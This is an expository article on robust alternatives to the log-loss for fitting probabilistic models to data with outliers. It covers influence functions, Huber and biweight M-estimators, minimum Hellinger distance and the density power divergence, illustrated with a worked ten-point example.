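# Bounded alternatives to the log-loss for training probabilistic models on data with outliers

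## Why one improbable observation can dominate the log-loss

A probabilistic model gives a probability to every possible observation, or a probability density if observations vary continuously. For example, a weather model gives a probability to rain tomorrow, and a language model gives one to each word that could come next. Training adjusts the model's numerical parameters to fit a collection of data. The usual measure of misfit is the log-loss, −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability the model gave to observation x and log is the natural logarithm. The log-loss is zero if the model was certain of what happened, and it grows without limit as p(x) approaches zero.

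Because the log-loss has no upper limit, a few outliers, meaning observations that do not come from the distribution the model should learn, can change the model's parameters a lot. Several replacements limit this effect. The main ones are the density power divergence, introduced in 1998, and the t-log-loss, which researchers developed from a modified logarithm between 1988 and 2011. The log-loss is hard to beat on data without outliers, so whether a replacement is worth using depends on how that advantage compares with the harm outliers cause.

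### Log-loss, likelihood and divergence

The likelihood of n independent observations is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each of them. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make this product as large as possible. The negative logarithm of the likelihood is the sum of the log-losses on the separate observations, so maximising the likelihood is the same as minimising the total log-loss.

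The log-loss also has a meaning as a distance. Let q be the distribution that produces the data. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the model p lies from q:

D(q, p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x)/p(x)] = −Σ q(x) log p(x) + Σ q(x) log q(x)

The divergence is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. On the right, −Σ q(x) log p(x) is the expected log-loss per observation. The other sum does not contain p, so the model with the lowest expected log-loss also has the smallest divergence, a result that appears as a lemma in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024). In practice, we have only a sample from q. For discrete outcomes, the same algebra works with the sample's frequencies in place of q, as in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Outcomes with the Total Variation Distance* (2020). Maximum likelihood therefore picks the model with the smallest divergence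 from the observed data, including any bad points.

### What one bad point does

The log-loss of an observation is 0.7 if the model gave it probability 0.5 and 13.8 if the model gave it probability 0.000001, so one observation at one in a million adds as much to the total as about twenty at one half. Training depends on how the loss changes with the probability, and that change depends only on the ratio of the new probability to the old one. Doubling a probability always lowers the loss by 0.7, so going from one in a million to two in a million reduces it as much as going from one half to certainty. The loss is infinite if the model gave probability zero to something that occurs. *Tracking Changing Probabilities via Dynamic Learners* (2024) treats this as a practical problem for systems that predict a stream of items and sooner or later encounter a new one.

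A sample of ten observations, nine at 0 and one at 10, illustrates the effect on an estimate. The model is a normal distribution with variance 1 and unknown mean μ, so the log-loss of an observation x is (x − μ)²/2 + 0.92, where the constant comes from the scaling factor of the normal density. The total log-loss is 9μ²/2 + (10 − μ)²/2 + 9.2. It is smallest at μ = 1, the average of the ten observations, where its derivative, 10μ − 10, is zero.

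| Mean of the model | Log-loss of the nine zeros | Log-loss of the observation at 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3 | 50.9 | 59.2 |
| 1 | 12.8 | 41.4 | 54.2 |
| 2 | 26.3 | 32.9 | 59.2 |

Moving the mean from 0 to 1 adds 4.5 to the loss of the nine zeros and subtracts 9.5 from the loss of the tenth observation, so the total loss falls. But no observation lies at 1, and the fit is now worse for nine-tenths of the data. The fit to the tenth observation is only slightly better, since the model still gives the value 10 a density of about 10⁻¹⁸. Fitting the variance as well leaves the mean at 1 and raises the variance to 9. If the tenth observation were 1,000, the estimated mean would be 100.

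The same effect occurs in real data, though it is less dramatic. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, re-examined a 1905 data set on two sleeping drugs that textbooks had copied for decades as an example of normally distributed data. Nine of the ten differences between the drugs lie between 0.0 and 2.4, and the other is 4.6. Removing this largest value lowers the mean from 1.58 to 1.24. The median of all ten is 1.30. Hampel tried ten alternatives to the mean, with very different designs, and all gave estimates between 1.24 and 1.40.

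### Three reasons for a low probability

Statisticians usually describe bad data with the contamination model. Each observation comes from the target distribution P with probability 1 − ε and from some other distribution Q with probability ε, so the data follow the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ. *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (Huber, 1964, reprinted 1992) built a theory of estimation on contaminated normal distributions. The natural reading of the ten-point sample is that P is centered near 0, Q produced the 10, and ε is about 0.1.

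That value is plausible. Hampel collected the available figures, which were 8 to 12 percent gross errors in a spot check of medical data in a clinic, and 5 percent certain errors plus another 2 percent suspected ones in a study of seismogram readings. Hampel concluded that 5 to 10 percent wrong values "seem to be the rule rather than the exception". These figures date from when data were copied by hand, and the share in a modern data set could be much lower or higher.

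The contamination model describes where outliers come from, but an observation's low probability does not prove that it is an outlier, because a low probability can have at least three causes.

The observation may be a recording error. Someone dropped a decimal point and 1.0 became 10, or measured a member of the wrong population.

An improbable observation may also be correct. Hampel's example is income, which has practically no upper limit. A very large income may be genuine, and anyone who wants the average income needs to include it. Hampel counted this among the situations where robust methods do not apply, and recommended little beyond treating the tails of the distribution with great care.

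An observation can also be improbable because the model is too simple. In *Robust Bayesian Learning for Reliable Wireless AI*, Zecchin (2022) uses data with two humps, 70 percent of them centred on 2 and 30 percent on −2, and models them with a single normal distribution with variance 1. Maximum likelihood would centre that normal at 0.8, where it gives the centre of the smaller hump a density of 0.008, about a twenty-fifth of what it gives the centre of the larger one. None of the data are wrong, but one normal curve with that variance cannot cover both humps.

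No function of p(x) alone can distinguish these cases. Under a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the density at 10 is about 8 × 10⁻²³, whatever the observation's cause. A loss that gives less weight to improbable observations will therefore do so for the slipped decimal point, the large income and the smaller hump. This is right for the decimal point, but it can be a serious mistake for the income, and for the two humps it means fitting one part of the data by neglecting the other.

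### Measuring sensitivity

The score, u(x), is the derivative of log p(x) with respect to the parameters, and it measures how strongly and in which direction each observation pulls the estimate. (Writers on forecasting also use "score" for a loss, as in "logarithmic score".) At the maximum-likelihood estimate, the scores normally add up to zero. For a normal distribution with variance 1, the score is x − μ, so at μ = 1 each of the nine zeros pulls with −1 and the observation at 10 pulls with +9. Every point has the same weight in this sum, however improbable it is, and *Variational Inference based on Robust Divergences* (2017) attributes the sensitivity of maximum likelihood to this equal weighting.

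The influence function is the rate at which an estimate changes when a tiny share of the data moves to a given point x. Write T(F) for the estimate from a distribution F, and δₓ for a distribution that puts everything on x. The influence of x is the limit of

[T((1 − ε)F + εδₓ) − T(F)] / ε

as ε goes to zero. Start from the nine zeros alone, whose mean is 0. Moving a share ε of the data to 10 makes the mean 10ε, so the influence of that point is 10, and a share of one tenth gives the shift of 1 already seen. At 1,000 the influence is 1,000. For the median of normal data with variance 1, by contrast, it never exceeds 1.25 in size, however far away x lies.

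Hampel notes that for maximum likelihood the influence function is a fixed multiple of the score. An outlier's effect therefore depends on the model as well as the loss. The score of a normal distribution grows linearly with distance, while that of a Student t-distribution, which has heavier tails, shrinks back towards zero. Fitting a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom and scale 1 to the ten points, still with the log-loss, gives an estimated centre of about 0.05 instead of 1. So a better choice of model is sometimes enough, but it requires knowing roughly what the tails look like, which is harder for an image classifier than for ten numbers.

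The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can make an estimate arbitrarily wrong. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, give it as 1/n for the mean of n observations and 1/2 for the median. In the ten-point sample, changing one value can make the mean arbitrarily wrong, but it takes five to do the same to the median. One half is also the highest breakdown point possible for a location estimator that shifts by the same constant when a constant is added to every observation. Without that condition, the breakdown point can be higher, but the estimator may be useless. For example, an estimator that always returns 0 never breaks down.

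Relative efficiency measures how much precision an outlier-resistant estimate gives up when the data contain no outliers. It is the variance of the maximum-likelihood estimate divided by the variance of the alternative, when the model is correct and the sample is large. The median of the ten points is 0, which seems a clearly better estimate than the mean for these data. But if all the observations came from a normal distribution, the median's relative efficiency would be 64 percent, so it would need about 157 observations to match the precision the mean gets from 100.

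### The case for the log-loss

No competitor can do better than 100 percent on this measure if it is a regular estimator, meaning that its large-sample error keeps the same distribution when the true parameter shifts very slightly. Hájek's convolution theorem of 1970 splits that error into two independent parts, a normal error whose variance is the inverse of the Fisher information (the variance of the score) and some further noise. The inverse Fisher information is therefore a lower bound on the large-sample variance of every regular estimator, as *Semiparametric posterior limits* (2013) states. *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* (2026) contains a version of the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

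Under ordinary smoothness conditions, maximum likelihood reaches the lower bound on variance. In the normal example, the Fisher information is 1 per observation, so the bound for ten observations is 0.1, which is exactly the variance of the sample mean. The regularity condition excludes estimators such as one that reports exactly 0 whenever the sample mean is close to 0, which does very well if the true mean is 0 but poorly if it is slightly different. Any regular estimator from a bounded loss can therefore at best match the variance of maximum likelihood on clean data from a correct model.

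The theorem's practical value depends on how nearly correct the model is. Hampel describes a 1960 calculation by the statistician John Tukey, who mixed a standard normal distribution with a small share of observations from one with three times the standard deviation. When 10 percent of observations come from the wider distribution, the efficiency of the mean drops to about 70 percent and the median becomes more efficient. Estimates of spread are even more sensitive. On exactly normal data, the average absolute deviation is only 88 percent as efficient as the standard deviation, but 0.18 percent contamination, too little to notice, is enough to make it the more efficient of the two.

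Another merit of the log-loss, which does not depend on large samples, is that it is proper. This means that its expected value is lowest when the model reports the true probabilities. If the value 10 turns up one time in ten, as in the ten-point sample, the expected log-loss is 0.33 for a model that gives it probability 0.1, 0.47 for one that gives it 0.01, and 0.69 for one that gives it 0.5. One minus the probability of what happened may look like a sensible loss, but it is not proper, because a model would minimize its expected value by giving the value 10 no probability. The log-loss is not the only proper loss, and Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) review many others in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*.

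The other merit of the log-loss is that it is local, meaning it depends only on the probability the model assigned to what happened. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, shows that non-local losses can rank forecasts in unfortunate ways, and recommends including the log-loss in every evaluation of probabilistic forecasts. In evaluation, a heavy penalty for assigning very low probability to what happened is often welcome, but the same penalty is the problem when a model is trained on data that contains errors.

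With three or more possible outcomes, the log-loss is essentially the only smooth loss that is both proper and local. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) credits this result to Bernardo (1979). A local loss is a function f(p) of only the probability p that the model gave to the outcome that occurred. If the true probabilities are qᵢ, the expected loss is Σ qᵢ f(pᵢ), where the pᵢ must add up to one. At a minimum under that constraint, qᵢ f′(pᵢ) has the same value for every outcome. A proper loss has its minimum at pᵢ = qᵢ, so q f′(q) must be the same for every q. Hence f′(q) is a constant divided by q, and f is a multiple of the logarithm plus a constant. A bounded loss must therefore either be minimized in expectation by probabilities other than the true ones or depend on the probabilities of outcomes that did not occur.

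## 1964 to 1994: limiting influence, and the first ways to keep efficiency

### M-estimators

In 1964 Peter Huber proposed replacing the squared term in the normal model's log-loss, (x − μ)²/2, with a function ρ(x − μ) that grows more slowly, and choosing the μ that minimizes Σ ρ(xᵢ − μ). Such estimators are called M-estimators because they generalize maximum likelihood. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, calls Huber's article the founding paper of its field because it contained the first general mathematical definitions of a model that is only approximately valid.

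At the minimum, Σ ψ(xᵢ − μ) = 0, where ψ is the derivative of ρ. Squared error gives ψ(e) = e, so an observation's pull grows with its residual, e = x − μ. Huber's function stops the growth at a limit b:

ψ(e) = e if |e| ≤ b; otherwise b for positive e and −b for negative e

The loss is then quadratic up to b and linear beyond it. The estimate approaches the mean as b grows and the median as b shrinks. Huber proved that when an unknown symmetric distribution supplies a share ε of the data, estimators between these two have the smallest worst-case variance. The best b depends on ε. The usual value, b = 1.345, gives 95 percent relative efficiency on normal data. It also minimizes the worst-case variance when ε is about 6 percent, which is close to the error rates Hampel found in real data.

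With w(e) = ψ(e)/e, the solution to the equation is a weighted mean, Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ. The weights depend on the estimate, so a computer updates the two in turn. For the ten-point sample, the starting estimate is the mean, 1. The observation at 10 then has residual 9 and weight 1.345/9 = 0.15, the zeros have weight 1, and the new estimate is 0.16. After two more rounds the estimate settles at 0.15, the same value it would reach if the tenth observation were 1,000.

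John Tukey's biweight function goes further and brings the pull back to zero:

ψ(e) = e(1 − (e/c)²)² if |e| ≤ c; otherwise 0

Here the usual constant for 95 percent efficiency is c = 4.685. The loss is bounded because ρ never exceeds c²/6, or about 3.7. The estimate for the ten-point sample is exactly 0, but μ = 10 also solves the equation because the nine zeros are too far from it to have any weight. The total loss is lower at μ = 0 (3.7) than at μ = 10 (33), but a search that starts at 10 will stay there. The median is a safer starting point. Both constants are for residuals with a standard deviation of 1, so with real data one first divides the residuals by an outlier-resistant estimate of their spread.

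### Designing the influence function

For an M-estimator, the influence function is ψ divided by its average slope, so the choice of ψ determines how much influence an observation at each distance can have. Hampel built a research programme on this idea, and *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974) applied it to a range of old and new estimators. The design problem is to find the most efficient estimator whose influence stays below a chosen limit. For the mean of a normal distribution, the solution is again Huber's function. Marazzi and Yohai treat a version of the problem for several parameters in *Optimal robust estimates using the Hellinger distance*.

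| Estimator | Relative efficiency | Largest influence | Influence of a point at 10 | Estimate from the ten-point sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100% | unlimited | 10 | 1 |
| Huber, b = 1.345 | 95% | 1.64 | 1.64 | 0.15 |
| Biweight, c = 4.685 | 95% | 1.77 | 0 | 0 |
| Median | 64% | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 |

The efficiencies and influences are for normal data with mean 0 and variance 1. With Huber's function, influence levels off, so a gross error shifts the estimate by the same small amount however large the error is. The biweight's influence peaks at a distance of about 2.1 and then returns to zero, so gross errors have no effect. But its peak is higher than Huber's limit, so moderate errors can shift the estimate slightly more.

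### Models without a residual

These functions suit problems that have a residual. Huber (1972), in *The 1972 Wald Lecture Robust Statistics*, still centred on estimates of location, with extensions to scale, regression and time series. For other models one can limit the score, which for a normal mean is the residual, but this can introduce a bias. Take an exponential distribution with mean θ, whose score is proportional to x/θ − 1. If we cap x/θ − 1 at 1 and solve as before, data from an exponential distribution with mean 1 give an estimate of 0.80, even with an unlimited number of observations and no outliers. The estimate is too low because the cap reduces the influence of large observations only. The equation needs a correction term, which has to be derived for each model.

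Another option is to apply a Huber-type function to the log-loss itself, as Pregibon did for logistic regression, a model that gives the probability of one of two classes. Feng, Xu and colleagues give the formula in *Robust Logistic Regression and Classification*. The loss equals the ordinary log-loss, t, when t is at most c, and 2√(tc) − c when t is larger. With c = 1, a label to which the model gave probability 0.000001 has a loss of 6.4 instead of 13.8.

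Pregibon's function does not protect against outliers with extreme input values, as Feng and colleagues note. For a badly misclassified point with input x, the log-loss grows in proportion to |x|, so the function multiplies the point's influence on the fit by a weight proportional to 1/√|x|. But in logistic regression the unweighted influence grows with |x|, so the weighted influence still grows like √|x|.

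Vajda (1986), in *Efficiency and Robustness Control via Distorted Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, covered a much wider class of models with a family of distorted likelihoods. A parameter α controls the distortion, and α = 0 gives ordinary maximum likelihood. Other values of α give estimators that resist outliers but are not efficient. Influence and variance change continuously as α moves away from zero, so a user can compare the possible compromises between robustness and efficiency and choose one.

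Statisticians long believed that no estimator could be both robust and efficient, according to *On minimum Hellinger distance estimation* (Wu and Karunamuni, 2009). An estimator's large-sample variance is normally the variance of its influence function, and it reaches the lower bound only if that function is the score divided by the Fisher information. If the score is unbounded, as it is for a normal mean, an efficient estimator must also have unbounded influence.

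### Minimum Hellinger distance

Beran (1977), in *Minimum Hellinger Distance Estimates for Parametric Models*, found an estimator that is fully efficient when the model is correct and still resists outliers. It picks the model density f closest to the density g of the data in Hellinger distance. Kepplinger and Vidyashankar (2025), in *Minimum Hellinger Distance Estimators for Complex Survey Designs*, write the square of this distance as

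H²(f, g) = ½ ∫ (√f(x) − √g(x))² dx = 1 − ∫ √(f(x)g(x)) dx

It is 0 if the densities are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all.

A sample of continuous measurements is a set of n separate points with no density, so its Hellinger distance from every continuous model is 1. The method therefore starts by smoothing the data with a kernel density estimate, which puts a small bump on each observation and averages the bumps. The width of the bumps is the bandwidth h. For counts or categories, the method uses the observed frequencies directly.

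Suppose smoothing turns the ten-point sample into a mixture f of two normal distributions with variance 1, 90 percent centred on 0 and 10 percent on 10. The overlap ∫ √(fg) between this mixture and a normal model g with variance 1 is about 0.95 if the model's mean is 0, 0.84 if it is 1 and 0.32 if it is 10. The mean that maximizes this overlap is within 0.0001 of 0, whereas minimizing the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the same mixture would give a mean of 1.

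The method is efficient because, when f and g are close, H² is approximately ⅛ ∫ (g − f)²/f and the Kullback-Leibler divergence is approximately four times as large. A constant factor does not move the minimum, so on a large sample from a correct model the two methods give almost the same estimate. *Approximate Information Tests on Statistical Submanifolds* (2019) states that, to first order, the error of both estimators is the average score divided by the Fisher information.

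Beran also proved that the estimator has the best worst-case performance over a small Hellinger neighbourhood of the model. *Efficient Robust Estimates in Parametric Models* objects that this neighbourhood does not allow for rounding. Rounding to one decimal place moves no value by more than 0.05, but it makes the distribution discrete, which puts it at the maximum Hellinger distance from every continuous model. Millar (1981), in *Robust Estimation Via Minimum Distance Methods*, studied distances between cumulative distributions, which rounding barely changes, and showed that the choice of distance determines the kind of contamination the estimator protects against.

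### Why the influence function misses the robustness

Beran's estimator is efficient, so at the model it has the same influence function as maximum likelihood and should be no better by Hampel's criterion. For a normal mean, this function grows without limit. Beran had already argued in *Robust Location Estimates* that an estimator can be called robust without having bounded influence, and Lindsay (1994) explained how this is possible in *Efficiency Versus Robustness*.

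The influence function describes only the effect of a vanishingly small share of bad data. Lindsay instead looked at the relative excess of data over the model at each point, δ = (g − f)/f. Maximum likelihood and minimum Hellinger distance both solve an equation of the form

∫ A(δ(x)) f′(x) dx = 0

where f′ is the derivative of the model density with respect to the parameter. Lindsay's name for A is the residual adjustment function. For maximum likelihood, A(δ) = δ. For the Hellinger distance, A(δ) = 2(√(1 + δ) − 1). Both have slope 1 at δ = 0, which is why the influence functions agree, but they separate quickly. An excess of 0.1 counts as 0.098 under the Hellinger distance, and an excess of 10,000 counts as only 198.

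δ is large at an outlier, where the data have some density and the model has almost none. Under maximum likelihood, the outlier contributes about g times the score, and the score grows as the outlier moves away. Under the Hellinger distance, it contributes about 2√(gf) times the score. In a normal model, f falls much faster than the score grows, so this contribution vanishes. Lindsay also proved a breakdown point of 50 percent, the same as the median's.

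Basu and Lindsay (1994), in *Minimum Disparity Estimation for Continuous Models*, calculated how soon the influence function becomes misleading. Suppose we estimate a normal mean with a bandwidth of 0.5, and one observation in a thousand moves to 4. The influence function predicts that the estimate will shift by 0.004. The next term of the expansion, which depends on the curvature of A and is zero for maximum likelihood, reduces that shift by 0.0018.

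They also ran a simulation with 50 samples of 50 observations from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then replaced five observations in each sample with the value 3. Some of their results were:

| Estimator | Standard deviation, clean data | Average estimate, contaminated data | Standard deviation, contaminated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.144 | 0.306 | 0.132 |
| Huber, b = 1.3 | 0.151 | 0.179 | 0.155 |
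| Hellinger, h = 0.1 | 0.148 | 0.114 | 0.170 |
| Hellinger, h = 0.3 | 0.147 | 0.177 | 0.166 |
| Hellinger, h = 0.9 | 0.145 | 0.262 | 0.146 |

At h = 0.3 the Hellinger estimator has about the same bias as Huber's, but is more precise on clean data and less precise on contaminated data. Fifty samples are too few to measure such small differences well. The effect of the outlier's distance is clearer. When Basu and Lindsay moved the bad value from 3 towards 12, the average Hellinger estimate had practically returned to its uncontaminated value by 7, while the mean kept moving.

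The Hellinger distance has a weakness at the opposite extreme, where the model expects data but there are none. In these gaps, δ = −1 and A is −2, twice the maximum likelihood value of −1. Hooker (2013) notes this weakness in *Consistency, efficiency and robustness of conditional disparity methods* and points to a related distance, based on e^(−δ), that handles both gaps and outliers.

### The bandwidth problem

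The bandwidth h has to shrink at the right speed as the sample grows. For one-dimensional data, *Private Minimum Hellinger Distance Estimation via Hellinger Distance Differential Privacy* (2025) requires that h and √n·h² go to zero while √n·h goes to infinity. So h must shrink faster than n^(−1/4), to keep the blurring from biasing the estimate, but more slowly than n^(−1/2), to keep the density estimate from becoming too rough. The textbook bandwidth for density estimation, proportional to n^(−1/5), shrinks too slowly.

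In d dimensions the last condition becomes √n·h^d → ∞, as in Hooker's paper. When d = 2, no bandwidth works, because √n·h² would have to go to both zero and infinity. Hooker credits Tamura and Boos (1986) with observing that the bias in more than one dimension can be larger than n^(−1/2), the order of the sampling error.

The density estimate also gets worse as the number of dimensions, d, grows. Kepplinger and Vidyashankar show that its error with the best bandwidth is proportional to n^(−β/(2β + d)), where n is the number of observations and β measures how smooth the true density is. For β = 2, halving the error takes about 6 times as many observations in one dimension, 128 times as many in ten, and more than 10¹⁵ times as many in a hundred.

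Basu and Lindsay proposed smoothing the model with the same kernel as the data, so that the blurring affects both equally and the bandwidth h no longer has to shrink. For a normal model and a normal kernel, this loses no information at any bandwidth, and they found similar kernels for the gamma and Poisson distributions. But the bandwidth still affects robustness. In their simulation, raising h from 0.1 to 0.9 more than doubled the bias and brought it close to the mean's.

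The method remains practical in low dimensions. Hooker's simulations took about ten times as long as maximum likelihood. Kepplinger and Vidyashankar applied the estimator to water consumption in a US health survey, where it stayed stable despite extreme answers that distorted the maximum likelihood estimates. Few others have applied it to continuous models other than the normal distribution. Basu, Mandal and colleagues (2013), in *Testing statistical hypotheses based on the density power divergence*, blame this on the complications of kernel smoothing. The density power divergence of 1998 needs no density estimate, but its estimators are not fully efficient.

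## 1998: the density power divergence

The density power divergence measures how far a model density f lies from the density g of the data. Basu, Harris and colleagues (1998), in *Robust and efficient estimation by minimising a density power divergence*, defined it for every α greater than 0 as

d(g, f) = ∫ [f^(1+α) − (1 + 1/α) g f^α + (1/α) g^(1+α)] dx

For counts or categories, a sum replaces the integral.

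### From Kullback-Leibler to squared distance

The divergence is zero if the two densities agree and positive if they differ. At any point, with g held fixed, the derivative of the integrand with respect to f is (1 + α) f^(α−1) (f − g), which is negative when f is below g and positive when f is above it. The integrand is therefore smallest at f = g, where it equals g^(1+α) (1 − 1 − 1/α + 1/α) = 0.

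*The B-Exponential Divergence and its Generalizations with Applications to Parametric Estimation* (Mukherjee, Mandal and Basu, 2018) gives a geometric version of this argument. The integrand is the gap at y = g between the convex curve B(y) = (y^(1+α) − y)/α and its tangent at y = f. A convex curve never goes below its tangent, so the gap is never negative.

At α = 1 the integrand is f² − 2gf + g² = (f − g)², so the divergence is the squared distance between the densities. For α close to 0, it helps to group the terms as

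f^(1+α) − g f^α + g (g^α − f^α)/α

As α approaches 0, the first two terms approach f − g, which integrates to zero because both densities integrate to 1. The fraction approaches log g − log f. This leaves ∫ g log(g/f), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, so α = 0 gives maximum likelihood estimation.

Hjort (1994) had already proposed minimizing an estimate of the integrated squared error and, separately, a robust version of the Kullback–Leibler distance, in *Minimum L2 and Robust Kullback–Leibler Estimation*. The 1998 family connects the squared-error method to maximum likelihood through a continuous range of methods in between.

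### Why no density estimate is needed

Of the three terms in the divergence, (1/α) ∫ g^(1+α) does not contain the model, so it has no effect on the minimum. The term ∫ f^(1+α) contains only the model. The data density meets the model only in ∫ g f^α, which is the expected value of f(x)^α for an observation x from g. The sample average estimates this directly, so the quantity to minimize is

∫ f^(1+α) dx − (1 + 1/α) (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ)^α

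This is the density power loss. Its second term is the t-log-loss up to scale and a constant, and the integral is a correction term.

The Hellinger distance contains ∫ √(fg) instead. Because g is under a square root, the integral can't be estimated by averaging over the observations, so Beran's method has to smooth the data first. Kuchibhotla, Mukherjee and Basu (2017), in *Statistical Inference based on Bridge Divergences*, call a divergence "decomposable" if g appears only to the first power in any term that also involves the model. Such divergences avoid both the choice of a bandwidth and the trouble with two or more dimensions.

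The same property helps with incomplete data. In survival studies, some patients leave before the event of interest, so we know only that their survival time exceeds some value. *Robust and efficient parametric estimation for censored survival data* (Basu, Basu and Jones, 2006) replaces the plain average of f(x)^α with a weighted one. The weights come from the Kaplan-Meier estimator, the standard estimate of a survival curve from such data.

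### The estimating equation

At a minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to the parameters is zero. The derivative of f^α is α f^α u, where u is the score, and the derivative of f^(1+α) is (1 + α) f^(1+α) u. Substituting both and dividing by 1 + α gives

(1/n) Σ f(xᵢ)^α u(xᵢ) = ∫ f^(1+α) u dx

Maximum likelihood sets the unweighted sum of the scores to zero, whereas the density power divergence weights each score by f(x)^α. An observation with a hundred-millionth of the density of another gets a hundredth of its weight at α = 0.25 and about a sixth at α = 0.1.

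The right-hand side is the expected value of the left-hand side when the data come from f, so the equation is correct on average at the true parameters. Without the integral, it would usually be biased. For an exponential distribution with mean θ, the score is proportional to x/θ − 1 and the weight to exp(−αx/θ). If the true mean is 1 and we set the weighted sum to zero, the estimate approaches 1 − α as the number of observations grows, or 0.75 at α = 0.25. On the same scale, the integral contributes −α/(1 + α)², which moves the estimate back to 1. The same formula gives the correction for every model, whereas a capped score needs a separate correction for each.

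The integral still has to be computed. For a normal distribution it is (2πσ²)^(−α/2)/√(1 + α), and the exponential, gamma and Weibull distributions have similar formulas. But Okuno (2023), in *Minimizing robust density power-based divergences for general parametric density models*, points out that most models, including mixtures of normal distributions, have no such formula, and that numerical integration at every training step is slow. Okuno instead draws a few random points from the current model at each step and averages f^α u over them. This gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of the integral, and the noise averages out over many steps. Ten points per step were enough in Okuno's experiments.

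The integral can also restrict the estimates. Basu, Basu and Jones note that for a Weibull distribution with shape parameter b, it is infinite when b is α/(1 + α) or less. The estimated shape is therefore always above that value, which is 0.2 at α = 0.25 and 0.5 at α = 1, even when the true shape is below it.

### Influence and efficiency for a normal mean

For a normal distribution with variance 1 and unknown mean μ, ∫ f^(1+α) is the same for every μ, so the right-hand side of the estimating equation is zero. What remains is

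Σ (xᵢ − μ) exp(−α(xᵢ − μ)²/2) = 0

For the mean of a normal distribution, minimising the density power divergence gives an M-estimator with ψ(z) = z exp(−αz²/2), where z is an observation's distance from the mean in standard deviations. The derivative of ψ is (1 − αz²) exp(−αz²/2), which is zero at z = 1/√α. An observation's influence on the estimate therefore grows up to a distance of 1/√α standard deviations and then falls towards zero.

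The influence function is ψ divided by its average slope. If z has a standard normal distribution, the average of exp(−αz²/2) is (1 + α)^(−1/2) and the average of z² exp(−αz²/2) is (1 + α)^(−3/2). The average slope is therefore

(1 + α)^(−1/2) − α(1 + α)^(−3/2) = (1 + α)^(−3/2)

and the influence of a point at z is (1 + α)^(3/2) z exp(−αz²/2).

The large-sample variance, per observation, is the average square of the influence. The average of z² exp(−αz²) is (1 + 2α)^(−3/2), so the variance is (1 + α)³/(1 + 2α)^(3/2). For maximum likelihood it is 1. Hence

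relative efficiency = (1 + 2α)^(3/2)/(1 + α)³ = [1 − (α/(1 + α))²]^(3/2)

For small α, the efficiency is about 1 − 1.5α². The loss grows with the square of α, so a small α reduces efficiency only slightly.

| α | Efficiency, mean | Efficiency, standard deviation | Distance of greatest influence | Greatest influence | Influence of a point at 3 | Influence of a point at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
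| 0 | 100% | 100% | none | unlimited | 3 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 98.8% | 97.6% | 3.16 | 2.21 | 2.21 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 94.1% | 88.8% | 2 | 1.70 | 1.36 | 0.00005 |
| 0.5 | 83.8% | 73.1% | 1.41 | 1.58 | 0.58 | practically 0 |
| 1 | 65.0% | 54.1% | 1 | 1.72 | 0.09 | practically 0 |

The influences are on the estimated mean. The estimated standard deviation loses more efficiency because the divergence gives less weight to observations far from the centre, which carry much of the information about spread. At α = 1, the estimated mean is barely more efficient than the median.

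The maximum influence of a single observation is smallest at α = 0.5. Raising α further reduces efficiency and increases the maximum influence, and the only gain is that outliers lose their influence at a shorter distance. Tuned to 95 percent efficiency (α = 0.22), the estimator is almost the same as Tukey's biweight. Its influence peaks at 1.73 and the biweight's at 1.77, both at a distance of 2.1. So for a normal mean, the density power divergence adds little to what statisticians already had. Its advantage is that the same method works for models that have no residual.

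The loss of efficiency depends on the model. For the mean of an exponential distribution, the same calculation gives an efficiency of 86 percent at α = 0.25 and 51 percent at α = 1. The loss can be much smaller when the data are grouped into intervals. *Checking the Cumulative Exposure Model* (2026) applies the estimator to tests of product lifetimes that record only the number of failures between inspections. Here the weights are powers of the interval probabilities. If those probabilities are similar, the weights are too, and the estimating equation is close to that of maximum likelihood.

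A different weight function can recover some of the lost efficiency. Mukherjee and colleagues multiply the weight by exp(−3f), which lowers it most where the density is highest, making the weights more even. At α = 1 this raises the efficiency for a normal mean from 65 to 83 percent, and in their simulations such changes did not noticeably reduce robustness. The resulting equation no longer comes from a divergence with a closed formula.

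### Three roots in the ten-point sample

For nine observations at 0 and one at 10, with α = 0.25, the estimating equation is

−9μ exp(−μ²/8) + (10 − μ) exp(−(10 − μ)²/8) = 0

Near μ = 0, the observation at 10 has weight exp(−12.5), or about 0.0000037, and the zeros have weight 1. The solution is μ ≈ 10 × 0.0000037/9, or about 0.000004. The mean was 1 and Huber's estimate was 0.15.

The equation has another solution near 10. There the observation at 10 has weight 1 and each zero has the tiny weight, so the nine zeros move the solution only from 10 to 9.9997. A third solution, at 6.05, is the local maximum of the loss between the other two.

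| Mean of the model | Density power loss, α = 0.25 | Type of point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000004 | −2.87 | lowest minimum |
| 6.05 | 0.62 | maximum |
| 9.9997 | 0.31 | local minimum |

Unlike the log-loss for a normal mean, the density power loss is not convex, so the result of a downhill search can depend on where it starts. Here, a search that starts above 6.05 ends at the outlier. When an equation of this kind has several roots, Mukherjee and colleagues suggest choosing the one with the lowest loss, which in this example is the root near 0.

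A poor starting point can also keep the search from moving. Repeated reweighting that starts from the mean of the ten points, 1, gives 0.00005 after one round and 0.000004 after two. But if the tenth observation were 1,000, the mean would be 100, where every weight is below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds such numbers to zero, so a search that starts there cannot move. The median, 0, is a good starting point in both cases.

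In this sample, a smaller α also removes the extra roots, which exist only if α is above about 0.11. At α = 0.1 the loss has a single minimum, at 0.0075, still very close to the nine zeros. One could therefore start with a small α, where the loss is nearly convex, and increase it gradually.

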